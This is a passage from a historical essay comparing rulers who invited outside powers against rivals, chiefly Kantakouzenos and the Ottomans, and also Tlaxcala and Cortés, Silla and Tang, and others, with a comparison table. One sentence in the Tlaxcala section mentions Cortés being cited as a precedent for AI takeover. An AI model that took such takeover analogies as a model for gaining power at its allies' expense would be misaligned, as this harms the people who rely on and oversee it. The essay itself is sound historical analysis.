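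With Umur's help Kantakouzenos began to recover Thrace. In October 1344 a crusading fleet captured the harbour of Smyrna. Umur came to Thrace once more, in 1345, but he now had his own war to fight and could offer little help. He died in 1348 trying to retake the harbour fortress. Doukas writes that Umur was halfway up a scaling ladder when he lifted his helmet a little to see how far he had to go, and a crossbow bolt struck him between the eyebrows.

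Umur did great damage in Thrace but never kept a town there. He lived on the far side of the Aegean and depended on his ships to carry his men there and back. Kantakouzenos replaced him with a ruler whose lands faced Thrace across a narrow strait.

### Both sides bid for Orhan

Orhan ruled the Ottoman emirate, then one of several Turkish emirates in western Anatolia. He governed Bithynia, just across the water from Constantinople, and in the mid-1340s he annexed the emirate of Karasi, which gave him the Asian shore of the Dardanelles.

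According to Doukas, the regency approached Orhan first. Anna's envoys offered him a large sum in gold and allowed his men to sell any of Kantakouzenos's subjects they captured, or to ship them to Asia. Orhan sent ten thousand men. The people of Constantinople welcomed them, in Doukas's words "not knowing who they were summoning for help". After failing twice to beat Kantakouzenos in battle, the Turks turned to raiding villages. They led their prisoners into the capital in chains and flogged them in front of the inhabitants, so that somebody would take pity and buy them.

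In this account, Kantakouzenos made his own offer only after this. He promised to give Orhan his daughter Theodora in marriage with a large dowry, and to obey him as an ally. Orhan accepted in January 1346, and at least five thousand Turks returned with the envoys. The wedding took place that summer.

Doukas's figure of ten thousand men and his order of events both need caution. He wrote about a century later and was not a neutral witness, since his grandfather was one of some two hundred supporters of Kantakouzenos whom Apokaukos imprisoned in the old palace. In June 1345 Apokaukos came to inspect the new cells he was building for them, and the prisoners killed him with his carpenters' tools. A mob then killed all but a handful of the prisoners, but the grandfather escaped. Doukas also makes plain mistakes. He writes that Kantakouzenos's son Matthew killed Orhan's son Suleiman in battle,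 although Suleiman survived to occupy Gallipoli.

The evidence that the regency competed for Turkish help is much stronger. Gibbon writes that the two factions bid against each other for the emirs' friendship and that each accused the other of starting it. He adds that whichever side had failed in the negotiations complained the loudest. After Orhan chose Kantakouzenos, Anna turned to Saruhan, another emirate on the Aegean coast, and obtained about six thousand men. They plundered Bulgaria and the country around Constantinople instead of fighting for her.

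Kantakouzenos maintained that he had turned to foreigners reluctantly and only after the regency had done so. But Nikephoros Gregoras, a scholar who was then his friend, reports that in the first winter of the war the regency's men intercepted letters from Kantakouzenos to the rulers of Serbia and Bulgaria. It remains uncertain which side turned to the Turks first. The order may not have mattered much to the people deciding, since each side could expect that if it did not hire Orhan's army, the other would.

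The marriage of Kantakouzenos's daughter Theodora to Orhan was supposed to make the alliance last. It gave Orhan a family interest in Kantakouzenos's success, but Theodora went to live in Bithynia, where her father could not protect her. If anything, this made her Orhan's hostage, and Kantakouzenos had no comparable means of making Orhan keep his side of the agreement.

With the new troops, Kantakouzenos wore down Thrace until the regency controlled little beyond the walls of the capital. Apokaukos, the regency's ablest member, was dead, and the others had quarrelled. In February 1347 an Italian officer named Facciolati let Kantakouzenos in through the Golden Gate. Anna wanted to go on defending the palace, but her own supporters talked her out of it. Under the settlement, John V married Kantakouzenos's daughter Helena and kept his title, while Kantakouzenos was to govern for ten years. Kantakouzenos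 thanked his Turkish troops, gave them presents and sent them home.

The Turkish troops left after the civil war ended in 1347. If the story had stopped there, it would count as a case in which the inviter survived, though the people of Thrace suffered terribly. In his short account in *The Prince*, Machiavelli says that ten thousand Turks refused to leave when the war ended. He omits this first departure and the years afterward in which Kantakouzenos depended on the Turks.

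### An emperor who could not do without his allies

The treasury was almost empty when Kantakouzenos won the war. At his coronation banquet in 1347 the guests ate from pewter and earthenware, and most of the jewels were coloured glass. The Black Death arrived the same year. Serbia had taken so much territory that the empire now consisted of Thrace and scattered enclaves around the Aegean. He had also disappointed the nobles who had fought for him, some of whom had lost everything in his cause, because his amnesty let their enemies keep their property. With little money and little support at home, he continued to rely on Orhan's soldiers.

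Kantakouzenos had no control over where the Turks went or when. In 1348 he was chasing Turkish raiders through Thrace. According to his own account, published in an English extract by De Re Militari, he set out with whatever men he had because he feared the raiders would be back in Asia with their booty before he could collect an army. He then found them camped on ground too rough for his heavy cavalry and had to hide and wait. The next year he summoned Ottoman troops for a campaign to stop Thessalonica, the empire's second city, from being surrendered to the Serbs. Edwin Pears, in *Destruction of the Greek Empire*, records that they crossed the Hebros and then withdrew, for reasons that remain unclear. Kantakouzenos had to finish the campaign with a different body of Turks.

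Kantakouzenos also had difficulty paying the Turks. When Simeon, the grand prince of Moscow, sent money to repair the church of Hagia Sophia, Kantakouzenos gave it to them, according to Vasiliev's *A History of the Byzantine Empire*.

Orhan also pursued his own foreign policy. The Genoese held Galata, the trading suburb facing Constantinople, and Kantakouzenos had fought them over customs revenue and his attempt to rebuild the fleet. When they later went to war with Venice, he sided with the Venetians. Orhan, his son-in-law, was on good terms with the Genoese and allied with them. This broke no known promise to Kantakouzenos, but according to Vasilief, it forced him to abandon Venice in 1352 and make peace with Genoa.

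### The second war

The peace with Genoa gave Venice a reason to support John V, who was now about twenty and living in Thessalonica. John resented being kept from power, and the Serbs were also encouraging him. His mother went to Thessalonica to mediate, without lasting success. In the summer of 1352, using Venetian money, John attacked the territory around Adrianople that Kantakouzenos had given to his son Matthew. Kantakouzenos came to Matthew's aid with Turkish troops.

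John V then turned to the Serbs and Bulgarians, and Dušan sent several thousand horsemen. Orhan sent his father-in-law, Kantakouzenos, about ten thousand under Suleiman, and in October they routed the Serbs and Bulgarians near Didymoteichon (Demotika in older histories). Foreign soldiers did most of the fighting on both sides of a battle over which Byzantine emperor would rule.

John fled to the island of Tenedos. Kantakouzenos gave up his old claim to be protecting John's family, the Palaiologoi. He removed John's name from the public acclamations and in 1353 had Matthew proclaimed emperor. The patriarch, Kallistos, refused to crown Matthew and left his post. Many people in Constantinople had accepted Kantakouzenos as John's guardian and colleague, but they saw replacing John as open usurpation.

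### Tzympe and Gallipoli

During the fighting of 1352 the Ottomans occupied Tzympe, a small fortress on the Gallipoli peninsula, which forms the European side of the Dardanelles. FHW's *New internal conflict* describes a seizure. In other accounts Kantakouzenos assigned the fortress to Suleiman's troops as quarters, and Vasilief thinks it quite possible that the first Turkish settlements on the peninsula had his knowledge and consent. If he did assign it, he gave the Ottomans their first foothold himself, probably as a temporary convenience. Either way, the soldiers were still in Tzympe after the campaign and no longer needed an invitation to be in Europe.

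Kantakouzenos offered the Ottomans ten thousand gold coins to leave. They were still negotiating when an earthquake struck the southern coast of Thrace on 2 March 1354 and ruined many of its towns and fortresses. The survivors fled Gallipoli, the main port on the peninsula. Suleiman crossed the strait with soldiers and settlers and occupied Gallipoli and other deserted places nearby. Vasilief describes how the Ottomans rebuilt Gallipoli's walls, constructed an arsenal and installed a large garrison.

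Kantakouzenos protested to his son-in-law Orhan and offered four times the earlier sum. Suleiman replied that he had no duty to return the towns, because he had not taken them by force and God had opened them to him. Orhan agreed to meet near Nicomedia, but when Kantakouzenos arrived, he received a message that Orhan was too ill to travel.

Kantakouzenos could not have predicted the earthquake, which ruined towns along the whole coast. But the Ottomans exploited it within days because they already had a garrison on the peninsula, knew the roads and had carried armies across the strait for years. Doukas writes that by this time the Turks had found all the routes into and out of Thrace and were crossing in very small boats.

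Orhan had good reason to refuse to sell Gallipoli. With it, he could move troops into Europe whenever he liked, and he would be stronger in every later negotiation with the Byzantines. No sum that Kantakouzenos could raise was worth as much. Orhan's marriage to Kantakouzenos's daughter Theodora gave him no reason to accept either, because she was already his wife and her father badly needed to stay on good terms with him.

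Mladenov's *The Conquest of Galipoli by the Ottomans* (2019) goes further and accepts that Kantakouzenos signed a treaty that summer recognising the loss. If he did, he had stopped trying to recover the town at about the time its capture was turning the people of his capital against him.

### The fall of Kantakouzenos

The news from Gallipoli caused panic in Constantinople. Demetrios Kydones, a writer and former minister of Kantakouzenos, described people asking one another whether they were already caught in the barbarians' net. Anyone who could leave was hurrying to Italy, Spain or beyond.

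On 6 August 1354 the Venetian envoy in Constantinople reported that the Greeks were discontented with the emperor and his government and wanted protection against the Turks. They would prefer to be ruled by Venice or, failing that, by the king of Serbia or Hungary. Mladenov attributes Bulgaria's absence from this list to its weakness. Vasilief warns that it is hard to know how far the dispatch reflected opinion in the city. The envoy also had a motive for telling Venice that people wanted Venetian rule. If he was even partly right, some of the emperor's subjects wanted to hand the whole state to one outsider for protection against another.

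John V, still on Tenedos, reached an agreement with Francesco Gattilusio, a Genoese adventurer who had come looking for a piece of the empire to govern. According to Doukas, they approached the sea wall of Constantinople on a stormy night in late November. Gattilusio's rowers smashed empty oil jars against the stones and shouted that one of their ships had been wrecked. They promised the sentries a share of the cargo for their help. When the guards opened the gate, armed men rushed in, and by morning a crowd was cheering for John.

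On 10 December, nine months after the earthquake, Kantakouzenos gave up the throne and became a monk with the name Joasaph. He had ruled in Constantinople for less than eight years. Gattilusio married John V's sister and received the island of Lesbos, which his descendants still held when Doukas wrote. Matthew kept fighting for his own claim to the throne until the Serbs captured him in 1356. He gave up the claim in December 1357, with his father's encouragement.

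Kantakouzenos lost land to the outsider, his son-in-law Orhan, and his throne to his local rival. By keeping Gallipoli, Orhan destroyed what support Kantakouzenos had left, though he did not depose him or, as far as anyone knows, want to.

### His critics and his own defence

Gregoras, who judged Kantakouzenos most harshly, wrote that the emperor hated the Romans as much as he loved the barbarians. He also described Ottoman guests singing and dancing near the palace during a service in the imperial church and drawing the crowd away from the Gospel. During the first civil war, however, Gregoras had praised Kantakouzenos warmly, even while Turkish troops were ravaging Thrace for him. McLaughlin connects the change to a quarrel over theology. As emperor, Kantakouzenos backed the monk Gregory Palamas's teaching about the divine light, and Gregoras bitterly opposed it. Gregoras's criticism of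 the Turkish friendships may be fair, but he had other reasons to attack Kantakouzenos.

Kantakouzenos wrote his answer, the *Histories*, in the monastery and finished it sometime between 1364 and 1369, by which time the Ottomans had conquered most of Thrace. It runs to more than 1,700 pages in the standard printed edition. He wrote under the name Christodoulos, referred to himself in the third person and claimed to be free of hatred and favour.

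His defence rests mainly on who started the civil war. If Apokaukos and his circle forced it on him, they were also to blame for what he had to do to survive it. The *Histories* include a long discussion at Didymoteichon, just before the proclamation of 1341, in which he says he would rather die after an unfair trial than cause a civil war. His followers answer that they will fight whether he leads them or not, with Bulgarian or Serbian help if they need it, and that his refusal would be selfish. On this account, his refusal would not have kept foreign armies out. But Kantakouzenos composed the speeches himself more than twenty years later, in imitation of Thucydides, and the argument he gave his followers supports his own defence.

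McLaughlin compares the work to political spin rather than outright invention. Kantakouzenos often admits that things went badly, and he repeats insults against himself without answering them, but the only serious errors he concedes are being too trusting and forgiving. He explains his abdication in the same way, claiming that he had already decided to become a monk, could still have won, and gave up in despair of the Romans ever understanding what was good for them. Gibbon asks whether he can have hoped anyone would believe this.

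His version is hard to test because most of the regency's side has been lost, and so modern verdicts vary. Donald Nicol, his biographer, thought him "a great and much-maligned and misunderstood man", while another historian whom McLaughlin cites called him a demonic villain. Vasilief blames him only partly, noting that Dušan, Venice and Genoa were also interested in Turkish alliances, and believes that the Ottomans would have come to Europe without him.

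Kantakouzenos fought Turkish raiders when he could and tried to get both Tzympe and Gallipoli back, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that he deliberately betrayed the empire to the Turks. There is much stronger evidence that he knew how dangerous Turkish allies were and used them anyway. By 1352 he had seen them enslave his subjects, abandon a campaign and befriend his enemies, and he still brought over the largest Ottoman force he could get to defeat his son-in-law.

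### From Gallipoli to 1453

Nicol calls 1354 "the point of no return" for the empire in *The profit and honour of Venice* (2010), a chapter of his history of Byzantine relations with Venice. Orhan's son Murad I took Adrianople and Philippopolis, and the Ottomans later moved their capital to Adrianople. The emperors in Constantinople paid them tribute.

In 1366 Amadeus of Savoy, a cousin of John V, captured Gallipoli with a small crusading fleet and returned it to the Byzantines. They lost it again through another family quarrel. In 1376 John's son Andronikos IV overthrew his father with Genoese and Ottoman help, and he gave Gallipoli to Murad in return. John escaped and regained the throne in 1379, also with Ottoman help. Andronikos fled to Galata and took his elderly grandfather Kantakouzenos as a hostage. Kantakouzenos remained there until 1381 and died in the Peloponnese in 1383. The Ottomans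 captured Constantinople seventy years later, under Mehmed II.

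## Other rulers who invited an outsider, and those who kept their independence

The Song court and Kantakouzenos lost land to outsiders they had invited. Some other rulers who invited outsiders lost everything, but others beat their rival and stayed independent.

### Four invitations that ended in loss

The story of Vortigern and the Saxons rests on very little evidence. The earliest account comes from Gildas, a British cleric who probably wrote *On the Ruin of Britain* in the first half of the sixth century. In his version, Picts and Scots were raiding Britain after the Roman army had left, and an unnamed "proud tyrant" and his council brought in Saxons to fight them. Three shiploads of Saxons settled in the east of the island and sent home for more men. The Britons paid them in supplies, but the Saxons eventually complained that these were too small, broke the treaty and plundered the country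 as far as the western sea.

Gildas was writing a sermon on the sins of the Britons and gave no date for the invitation. Bede, a Northumbrian monk who wrote in 731, named the tyrant as Vortigern and the Saxon leaders as Hengist and Horsa, and placed their arrival around 449. The *History of the Britons*, a ninth-century compilation, added the legends that Vortigern gave away Kent to marry Hengist's daughter and that Hengist's men murdered the British nobles at a peace conference. The core of the story is plausible, because late Roman governments often settled foreign soldiers on their land in return for service, but no independent source confirms it. Gildas also reported that the Britons rallied and won a great victory at Mount Badon, so even in his account they did not lose the island all at once.

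Historians know much more about the Almoravids in Spain, partly because one of the rulers who invited them wrote his memoirs. By the 1080s Muslim Spain had split into small kingdoms called taifas, many of which paid tribute to Alfonso VI of León and Castile. After Alfonso took Toledo in 1085, King al-Mu'tamid of Seville and the rulers of Badajoz and Granada asked Yusuf ibn Tashfin for help. Yusuf led the Almoravids, a strict Muslim movement that had recently conquered Morocco. He demanded the port of Algeciras first. According to later chroniclers, when al-Mu'tamid was warned about the Almoravids, he answered that he would rather herd camels in Africa than pigs in Castile.

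Yusuf defeated Alfonso at Sagrajas in October 1086 and went home. He came back in 1088 to besiege a Castilian castle, but the siege failed while the taifa kings quarrelled and complained to him about one another. He returned in 1090 to depose them, with the backing of Muslim jurists who objected to the kings' illegal taxes and dealings with Christians. He took Granada that year, and his army took Seville in 1091. Al-Mu'tamid had turned to Alfonso for help, but the Almoravids beat the relief force. Al-Mu'tamid died in exile in Morocco, where Abd Allah, the former king of Granada, wrote his memoirs.

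In Egypt, Shawar tried to protect himself by calling in one outsider against another. He was vizier, or chief minister, to the Fatimid caliph until his rival Dirgham drove him out in 1163. He fled to Nur al-Din, the ruler of Damascus and Aleppo, and promised him a third of Egypt's revenue. Nur al-Din's general Shirkuh restored him to office in 1164. Shawar then refused to pay. When Shirkuh occupied Bilbeis in response, Shawar called in Amalric, the crusader king of Jerusalem. The two foreign armies fought to a standstill and went home. Much the same happened in 1167, except that Amalric left a garrison in Cairo.

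Shawar's method worked only while both outsiders preferred a weak Egypt to a war for all of it. In late 1168 Amalric decided to conquer the country, took Bilbeis and massacred its people. The caliph appealed to Nur al-Din, and Shirkuh marched in again. Amalric withdrew without a battle in January 1169, leaving Shirkuh's army as the only strong force in Egypt. Shirkuh's men seized Shawar within days, and the caliph had him executed. Shirkuh became vizier and died two months later. His nephew Saladin succeeded him and abolished the Fatimid caliphate in 1171.

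Ludovico Sforza governed Milan for his nephew, who was married to the daughter of Alfonso II of Naples. Fearing that Alfonso would remove him, Ludovico encouraged Charles VIII of France to press an old claim to Naples. Charles crossed the Alps in 1494 and took Naples the following February. By then Ludovico's nephew had died and Ludovico had become duke. Alarmed by how easily the French had won, he joined Venice and other powers in a league against Charles, who went back to France in 1495. Ludovico later lost Milan to Charles's successor, Louis XII, whom he had not invited.

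Charles died in 1498. His successor, Louis XII, had a claim to Milan through his grandmother, and he came to terms with most of France's other neighbours before acting on it. He conquered Milan in 1499 with the help of the Venetians, whom Machiavelli criticised for inviting him. Ludovico briefly retook the city with Swiss mercenaries, but the French captured him in April 1500, and he died in a French prison. Even if Ludovico had judged Charles's intentions perfectly, inviting him would still have shown the French the way into Italy and helped reveal how weak the Italian states were.

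### Tlaxcala and Cortés

The alliance between Tlaxcala and Hernán Cortés is harder to classify, because the Tlaxcalans tried to destroy the Spaniards before joining them. Tlaxcala was a confederacy of four provinces east of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. The Aztecs had surrounded it but not conquered it. Cortés wrote to the emperor Charles V that Tlaxcala's leaders told him the blockade had cut them off from salt and cotton, but they had chosen to go without rather than be subject to anyone (translated in Fitch, 2004, *Cortes Meets Xicotencatl, Tlaxcala Chief*). A year or two before Cortés arrived, the neighbouring city of Cholollan, now Cholula, had left its alliance with Tlaxcala and joined the Aztecs.

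In August 1519 envoys from the Totonacs, a coastal people who had already allied with Cortés, brought Tlaxcala an offer of friendship. According to Ocon's *La República de Los Indios*, the debate that followed split the confederacy's rulers. Maxixcatl, who ruled the province of Ocotelolco, wanted to accept. Xicotencatl the Elder, who ruled Tizatlan, and his son of the same name, who commanded the army, wanted to attack. They thought the Spaniards might be working with the Aztecs or might become a new rival. A third ruler suggested doing both. Tlaxcala would offer friendship while its army tried to drive the Spaniards off, and if the attack failed, Tlaxcala could blame other peoples in the area.

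The attack nearly succeeded. Hassig writes in *Xicotencatl*, a study of the younger Xicotencatl, that the fighting killed almost a fifth of the Spaniards and wounded nearly all the rest. Cortés was down to about 250 men and ten wounded horses, and was running out of food and ammunition. Hassig thinks Cortés would have lost if the Tlaxcalans had kept going. But their own losses were very high, and they had learned how useful the Spaniards could be. Armies in central Mexico rarely managed to break through each other's lines, because they all had much the same weapons. Spanish guns, crossbows and horsemen broke up infantry formations easily, and a large Tlaxcalan army could then pour through the gaps.

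The council told the younger Xicotencatl to stop fighting, but he refused until the troops from Ocotelolco and the allied city of Huexotzinco had left him. Hassig attributes much of this to the rivalry between Ocotelolco and Tizatlan. A victory would have made Xicotencatl the most powerful man in Tlaxcala, so Maxixcatl had reason to prefer peace, whatever he thought of the Spaniards.

Gibson's 1953 lecture, *Significación de la historia tlaxcalteca en el siglo XVI*, treats the battles as a Tlaxcalan defeat that led to the alliance, much as with other peoples whom Cortés fought. If so, the Tlaxcalans yielded and hardly count as inviters. Cortés's letter supports Gibson, since Cortés writes that they asked to become subjects of the Spanish crown to save their homes and families. But Cortés wanted his king to believe that he had won. The Tlaxcalans later seem to have behaved more like partners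 than like a beaten people, and Hassig's account explains this better.

The first campaign the Tlaxcalans and Spaniards fought together served Tlaxcalan interests. In October 1519 the allies went to Cholollan, which was not on the way to Tenochtitlan, and massacred its nobles. The Spaniards said they had discovered a plot involving a hidden Aztec army. Hassig finds no evidence for the army and points out that the massacre put rulers friendly to Tlaxcala back in power. According to Cañizares-Esguerra's review of *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, by the historian Matthew Restall, Restall argues that the Tlaxcalans chose the route and planned the massacre without the Spaniards.

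The Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in the summer of 1520. More than 865 Spaniards and about 1,000 Tlaxcalans died in the retreat, and the survivors struggled back to Tlaxcalan territory. *Xicotencatl and Other Tlaxcalan Leaders Promise to Help Spaniards* (Fitch, 2004) gives Cortés's account of their arrival. The people of the first town received them well but would sell them food only for gold. A few days later, the Tlaxcalan lords promised to help him until death.

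Tlaxcala could have ended the alliance at this point. The new Aztec ruler was offering peace, the Spaniards were exhausted, and the younger Xicotencatl argued for breaking with them. Instead the council demanded more in return for its help, including lordship over Cholollan, Huexotzinco and Tepeyacac, another nearby city.

These demands suggest that the Tlaxcalans expected to take over part of the Aztecs' position. Powerful cities in central Mexico taxed the places they conquered but usually left local rulers, religion and trade alone. *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), an essay by the archaeologist David Carballo, argues that Spain instead meant to control its empire directly, and that this difference explains why its native allies expected a different result. Hassig similarly thinks the local rulers fitted the Spaniards into their own older struggles and discovered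 too late that Cortés did not share their aims.

Tlaxcala and its neighbours reportedly sent 60,000 men to the siege of Tenochtitlan in 1521, while Cortés had fewer than a thousand Spaniards. The figure of 60,000 may be too high, but native allies clearly did most of the fighting. Tlaxcalan workers also prepared the timber for the thirteen ships Cortés used to control the lake around the city. Restall describes the siege as a war among factions of the Nahua, the peoples of central Mexico who shared the Aztecs' language.

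The balance between the allies had changed even before the city fell. Smallpox killed Maxixcatl in December 1520, leaving a boy of twelve or thirteen as his heir and the Xicotencatls as the strongest family in Tlaxcala. The next spring Cortés hanged the younger Xicotencatl, supposedly for deserting. Hassig doubts the charge because no one else is known to have been hanged for leaving the army during the war. He suspects that Cortés and a rival Tlaxcalan general wanted to get rid of Xicotencatl. By then Cortés had other allies in the valley and needed Tlaxcala less. Tlaxcala's rulers accepted the execution of their commander, less than a year after the Tlaxcalans had sheltered Cortés.

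Tlaxcala received better treatment than most of Mexico. It kept its own council, and the crown did not divide its people among Spanish settlers for labour and tribute. Mexico News Daily's *Tlaxcala’s role in the Conquest led to ongoing cultural repercussions* adds that Tlaxcalans could keep their Nahuatl family names. Gibson found that many of their other privileges were honorary or had little effect. The crown exempted them from tribute, but they paid it every year from 1521. They also had to work on the cathedral in Puebla despite another exemption.

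Gibson thinks that the native council was still strong around 1550. By the end of the century, epidemics had greatly reduced the population. Settlers had moved in, and their cattle were damaging Tlaxcalan fields. The authorities jailed native officials who could not pay the tribute, and the governors of the early seventeenth century were of mixed ancestry, many of them from elsewhere. Ocon is more positive and argues that Tlaxcalan leaders negotiated each stage of their subjection and kept a special relationship with the crown for three centuries. Their legal status could have lasted that long even as they lost most of the power that came with it.

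The Tlaxcalans also shaped the surviving record. They won most of their privileges by petitioning the king, and Gibson notes that these petitions seem to have left out the battles of 1519. Part of the evidence that the Tlaxcalans were loyal and willing allies therefore comes from people who stood to gain from saying so.

Refusing the alliance might not have saved Tlaxcala. In 1520 a larger Spanish expedition landed to arrest Cortés, and it brought smallpox. More Spaniards would probably have followed if the Tlaxcalans had killed him. Still, Cortés started out weaker than the Tlaxcalans and grew strong with their help. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has cited him as a precedent for an AI takeover.

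### Silla, the American colonies and Piedmont

Silla, a kingdom in southeastern Korea, destroyed two rivals with the help of China's Tang empire and then fought the empire off. The rivals were Baekje, to its west, and Goguryeo, to its north, which Tang had repeatedly tried and failed to conquer. According to *A Buffer Zone for Peace* (Kim, 2014), Silla was to get Baekje under the alliance and Tang was to get Goguryeo. The allies destroyed Baekje in 660 and Goguryeo in 668.

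Tang then tried to control all three kingdoms. It divided Baekje into Chinese districts and stationed 10,000 soldiers there, alongside 7,000 from Silla. In 663 it declared Silla itself a Chinese command, though only in name. After the fall of Goguryeo, it put 20,000 troops in Pyongyang under a new office, the Andong Protectorate, meant to supervise the whole peninsula.

Silla responded quickly, and from 670 it supported rebels in the territory Tang had occupied, including people Silla had recently helped Tang conquer. Open war followed, and Silla won important victories in 675 and 676. Tang moved the protectorate north to Liaodong, in what is now northeastern China.

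Tang was also fighting Tibet, and World History Encyclopedia says Silla won its two victories while Tang was preoccupied with that war. Tang needed some of the same people for both wars, including the general Xue Rengui. Asia Business Daily records that he lost badly to the Tibetans in 670. Tang then sent him against Silla, which beat him in 671 and 675, and he returned for the battle of 676. In 678 the Tang court discussed another attack on Silla but had to deal with the Tibetans first.

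Silla made peace easier by limiting its aims. It stopped near the Imjin River, well short of Goguryeo's old capital. Kim argues that Silla went to war because Tang had broken its promise about Baekje, and that it did not object to China's claim to be the centre of the world order. Tang could therefore leave Silla alone without giving up that claim. By the 730s the two were allies again, this time against Balhae, a new state to the north.

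The American colonies took more precautions with France. In the treaty of alliance of February 1778, France gave up any claim to the parts of North America that Britain had held. Later that year Congress considered invading Canada with France. George Washington objected that France might keep Quebec, whose people shared its language and religion, and so gain a foothold next to the United States. He wrote to the president of Congress that "no nation is to be trusted farther than it is bound by its interest," and Congress dropped the plan.

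About 5,500 French soldiers landed at Newport, Rhode Island, in 1780. The next year they helped Washington trap a British army at Yorktown while a French fleet kept the Royal Navy away. Most of the French soldiers sailed home at the end of 1782. France was also fighting Britain in the Caribbean, Europe and India, and had no army to spare for holding America. Britain also remained strong enough for the Americans to bargain with. In November 1782 American negotiators agreed to preliminary peace terms with Britain without telling the French first, because they suspected that France would trade away American claims to western land.

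Piedmont, the kingdom in northwestern Italy that led the country's unification, agreed in advance what it would give France for its help. Its prime minister, Cavour, met Napoleon III secretly in July 1858. France would help drive Austria out of northern Italy, and Piedmont would give France Savoy and probably Nice. The war began in April 1859, and the allies won at Magenta and Solferino in June. In July, Napoleon made an armistice with Austria without consulting Cavour. The French had suffered heavy losses, and Prussia was mobilising on the Rhine. Piedmont got Lombardy, but Austria kept Venetia, and Cavour resigned in fury.

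Cavour returned to office the following January and handed over Savoy and Nice in exchange for French acceptance of Piedmont's annexations in central Italy. Savoy was the ancestral land of Piedmont's royal family, but Piedmont gained far more territory than it lost, and its king became king of Italy in 1861. Napoleon had wanted a group of Italian states dependent on France and had not planned for a united Italy. French troops who had guarded the pope since before the war stayed in Rome for most of the 1860s and kept the Italians from taking the city. France withdrew them in 1870 for its war with Prussia, and Italy took Rome that September.

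### What the two groups have in common

| Inviter and outsider | How the outsider got in | Foothold | Did the rival survive as a counterweight? | Outsider's other commitments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vortigern and the Saxons, 5th century (partly legend) | Settled as soldiers in return for supplies | Yes, in eastern Britain | Unclear | None known | Britons eventually lost most of what is now England |
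| Taifa kings and the Almoravids, 1086–91 | Came to fight Castile | Yes, Algeciras | Yes, but it could not save them | Morocco, mostly secure | Yusuf deposed them |
| Song and the Jurchens, 1118–27 | Joint war on the Liao | No | No | Few after 1125 | Song lost the north |
| Shawar and Shirkuh, 1164–69 | Restored Shawar to office | Yes, at times | Dirgham died, and Jerusalem withdrew in 1169 | War with the crusaders | Shawar lost his office and his life |
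| Song and the Mongols, 1233–79 | Joint siege of Caizhou | No | No | Wars across Eurasia | Song lost everything, after 45 years |
| Kantakouzenos and the Ottomans, 1346–54 | Fought in a civil war | Yes, Tzympe and then Gallipoli | Yes, John V | Few | Lost Gallipoli, then the throne |
| Ludovico Sforza and France, 1494–1500 | Marched to Naples | Briefly, at Novara in 1495 | Naples fell, then recovered, but did not help him | Louis XII settled most of them first | Lost Milan |
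| Tlaxcala and Cortés, 1519–21 | Allied after a short war | Yes, a base and later all of central Mexico | No | None that held him back | Lost independence but won privileges |
| Silla and Tang, 660–676 | Joint war on Baekje and Goguryeo | Yes, garrisons in both | No | War with Tibet | Kept independence and gained land |
| American colonies and France, 1778–83 | Sent an army and a fleet | Newport, for a time | Yes, Britain | Worldwide war with Britain | Won independence |
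| Piedmont and France, 1859–60 | Sent an army against Austria | Not in Piedmont | Yes, Austria | Threat from Prussia | Gained most of Italy but ceded Savoy and Nice |

Whether a ruler gave the outsider a foothold does not reliably predict whether the ruler stayed independent. The Song lost to the Jurchens and the Mongols without giving either a foothold, while Silla survived even though thousands of Tang troops were in lands it had just helped to conquer. Whether an outsider can stay also depends on how many soldiers it can spare and what the inviter can do about them.

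The Americans benefited from their rival's survival because they could threaten to make a separate peace with Britain. Castile also survived its defeat at Sagrajas, but it could not rescue Seville. John V was no use to Kantakouzenos as a counterweight to the Ottomans because he wanted Kantakouzenos's throne. A surviving rival helps the inviter only if it is strong enough to resist the outsider and willing to deal with the inviter.

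The outsider's other commitments are the factor that best fits which rulers kept their independence. Tang was fighting Tibet, France was fighting Britain around the world in 1778, and Napoleon III feared Prussia, so each had a more urgent concern than conquering its ally. By contrast, the Jurchens had destroyed the Liao before they attacked the Song, and Louis XII had come to terms with most of his neighbours before he attacked Milan. But Nur al-Din took control of Egypt while he was also fighting the crusaders, and the Mongols' other wars delayed their conquest of the Song without preventing it.

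This pattern could easily be a coincidence. Five of the eleven outsiders had a serious commitment elsewhere, and all three inviters who kept their independence were dealing with one of those five. If other commitments made no difference, this would happen by chance 10 times in 165, or about 6% of the time. If we tried four unrelated features that were each as likely to fit by luck, at least one would fit about a fifth of the time. Even these figures make the pattern look stronger than it is, because they assume that someone chose the cases at random and judged each outsider's commitments without knowing the outcome.

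### How often invitations end badly

Nobody appears to have counted invitations across history, so we can't infer from the eight losses and three successes above how often inviters lose. People remember the disasters because chroniclers and political writers use them as warnings, while historians usually call a successful invitation an alliance.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose that rulers made 100 invitations and 20 ended in the loss of land or power. If historians wrote about 80% of the losses and 10% of the rest, their books would contain 16 disasters and 8 successes. Readers would think that two invitations in three went wrong, when the real figure was one in five.

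Political scientists have compiled lists of formal alliances made since 1815, but these mainly record what the members promised one another. To use them here, a researcher would have to work out who asked for help, against whom, and whether the helper later took anything. The lists also leave out informal deals, such as Shawar's, and most of the cases above, which happened long before 1815.

The closest large study, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), examined whether states usually manage to stop one power from dominating them all. It covered eight international systems across more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards a balance. Threatened states often tried to balance against the rising power, but they left the burden to one another, could not agree on who the main threat was, or failed to copy the reforms that had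 made the rising power strong. The study compares whole systems, so it does not give a success rate for individual states or for invitations, but it does show that a ruler who refused to invite an outsider and relied on his neighbours to help contain it was not necessarily safe either.

In one of the cases, several Greek states asked Rome for help against Philip V of Macedon in about 201–200 BC. The historian Arthur Eckstein discusses this crisis in a chapter of the companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007). The Greek states brought in a stronger power to balance against the king who threatened them. Rome defeated Philip and withdrew its army from Greece in 194 BC. It came back two years later to fight another king, and in 146 BC it destroyed Corinth and took control of Greece.

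In 194 BC this invitation would have counted as a success, as would Kantakouzenos's in 1347 and Ludovico Sforza's in 1495, when Charles VIII went home. Anyone counting such cases properly would have to decide how long to wait before calling an invitation safe, and the longer they waited, the harder it would be to blame the invitation for what happened next.

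## Blunder or hindsight: could the danger be seen and avoided?

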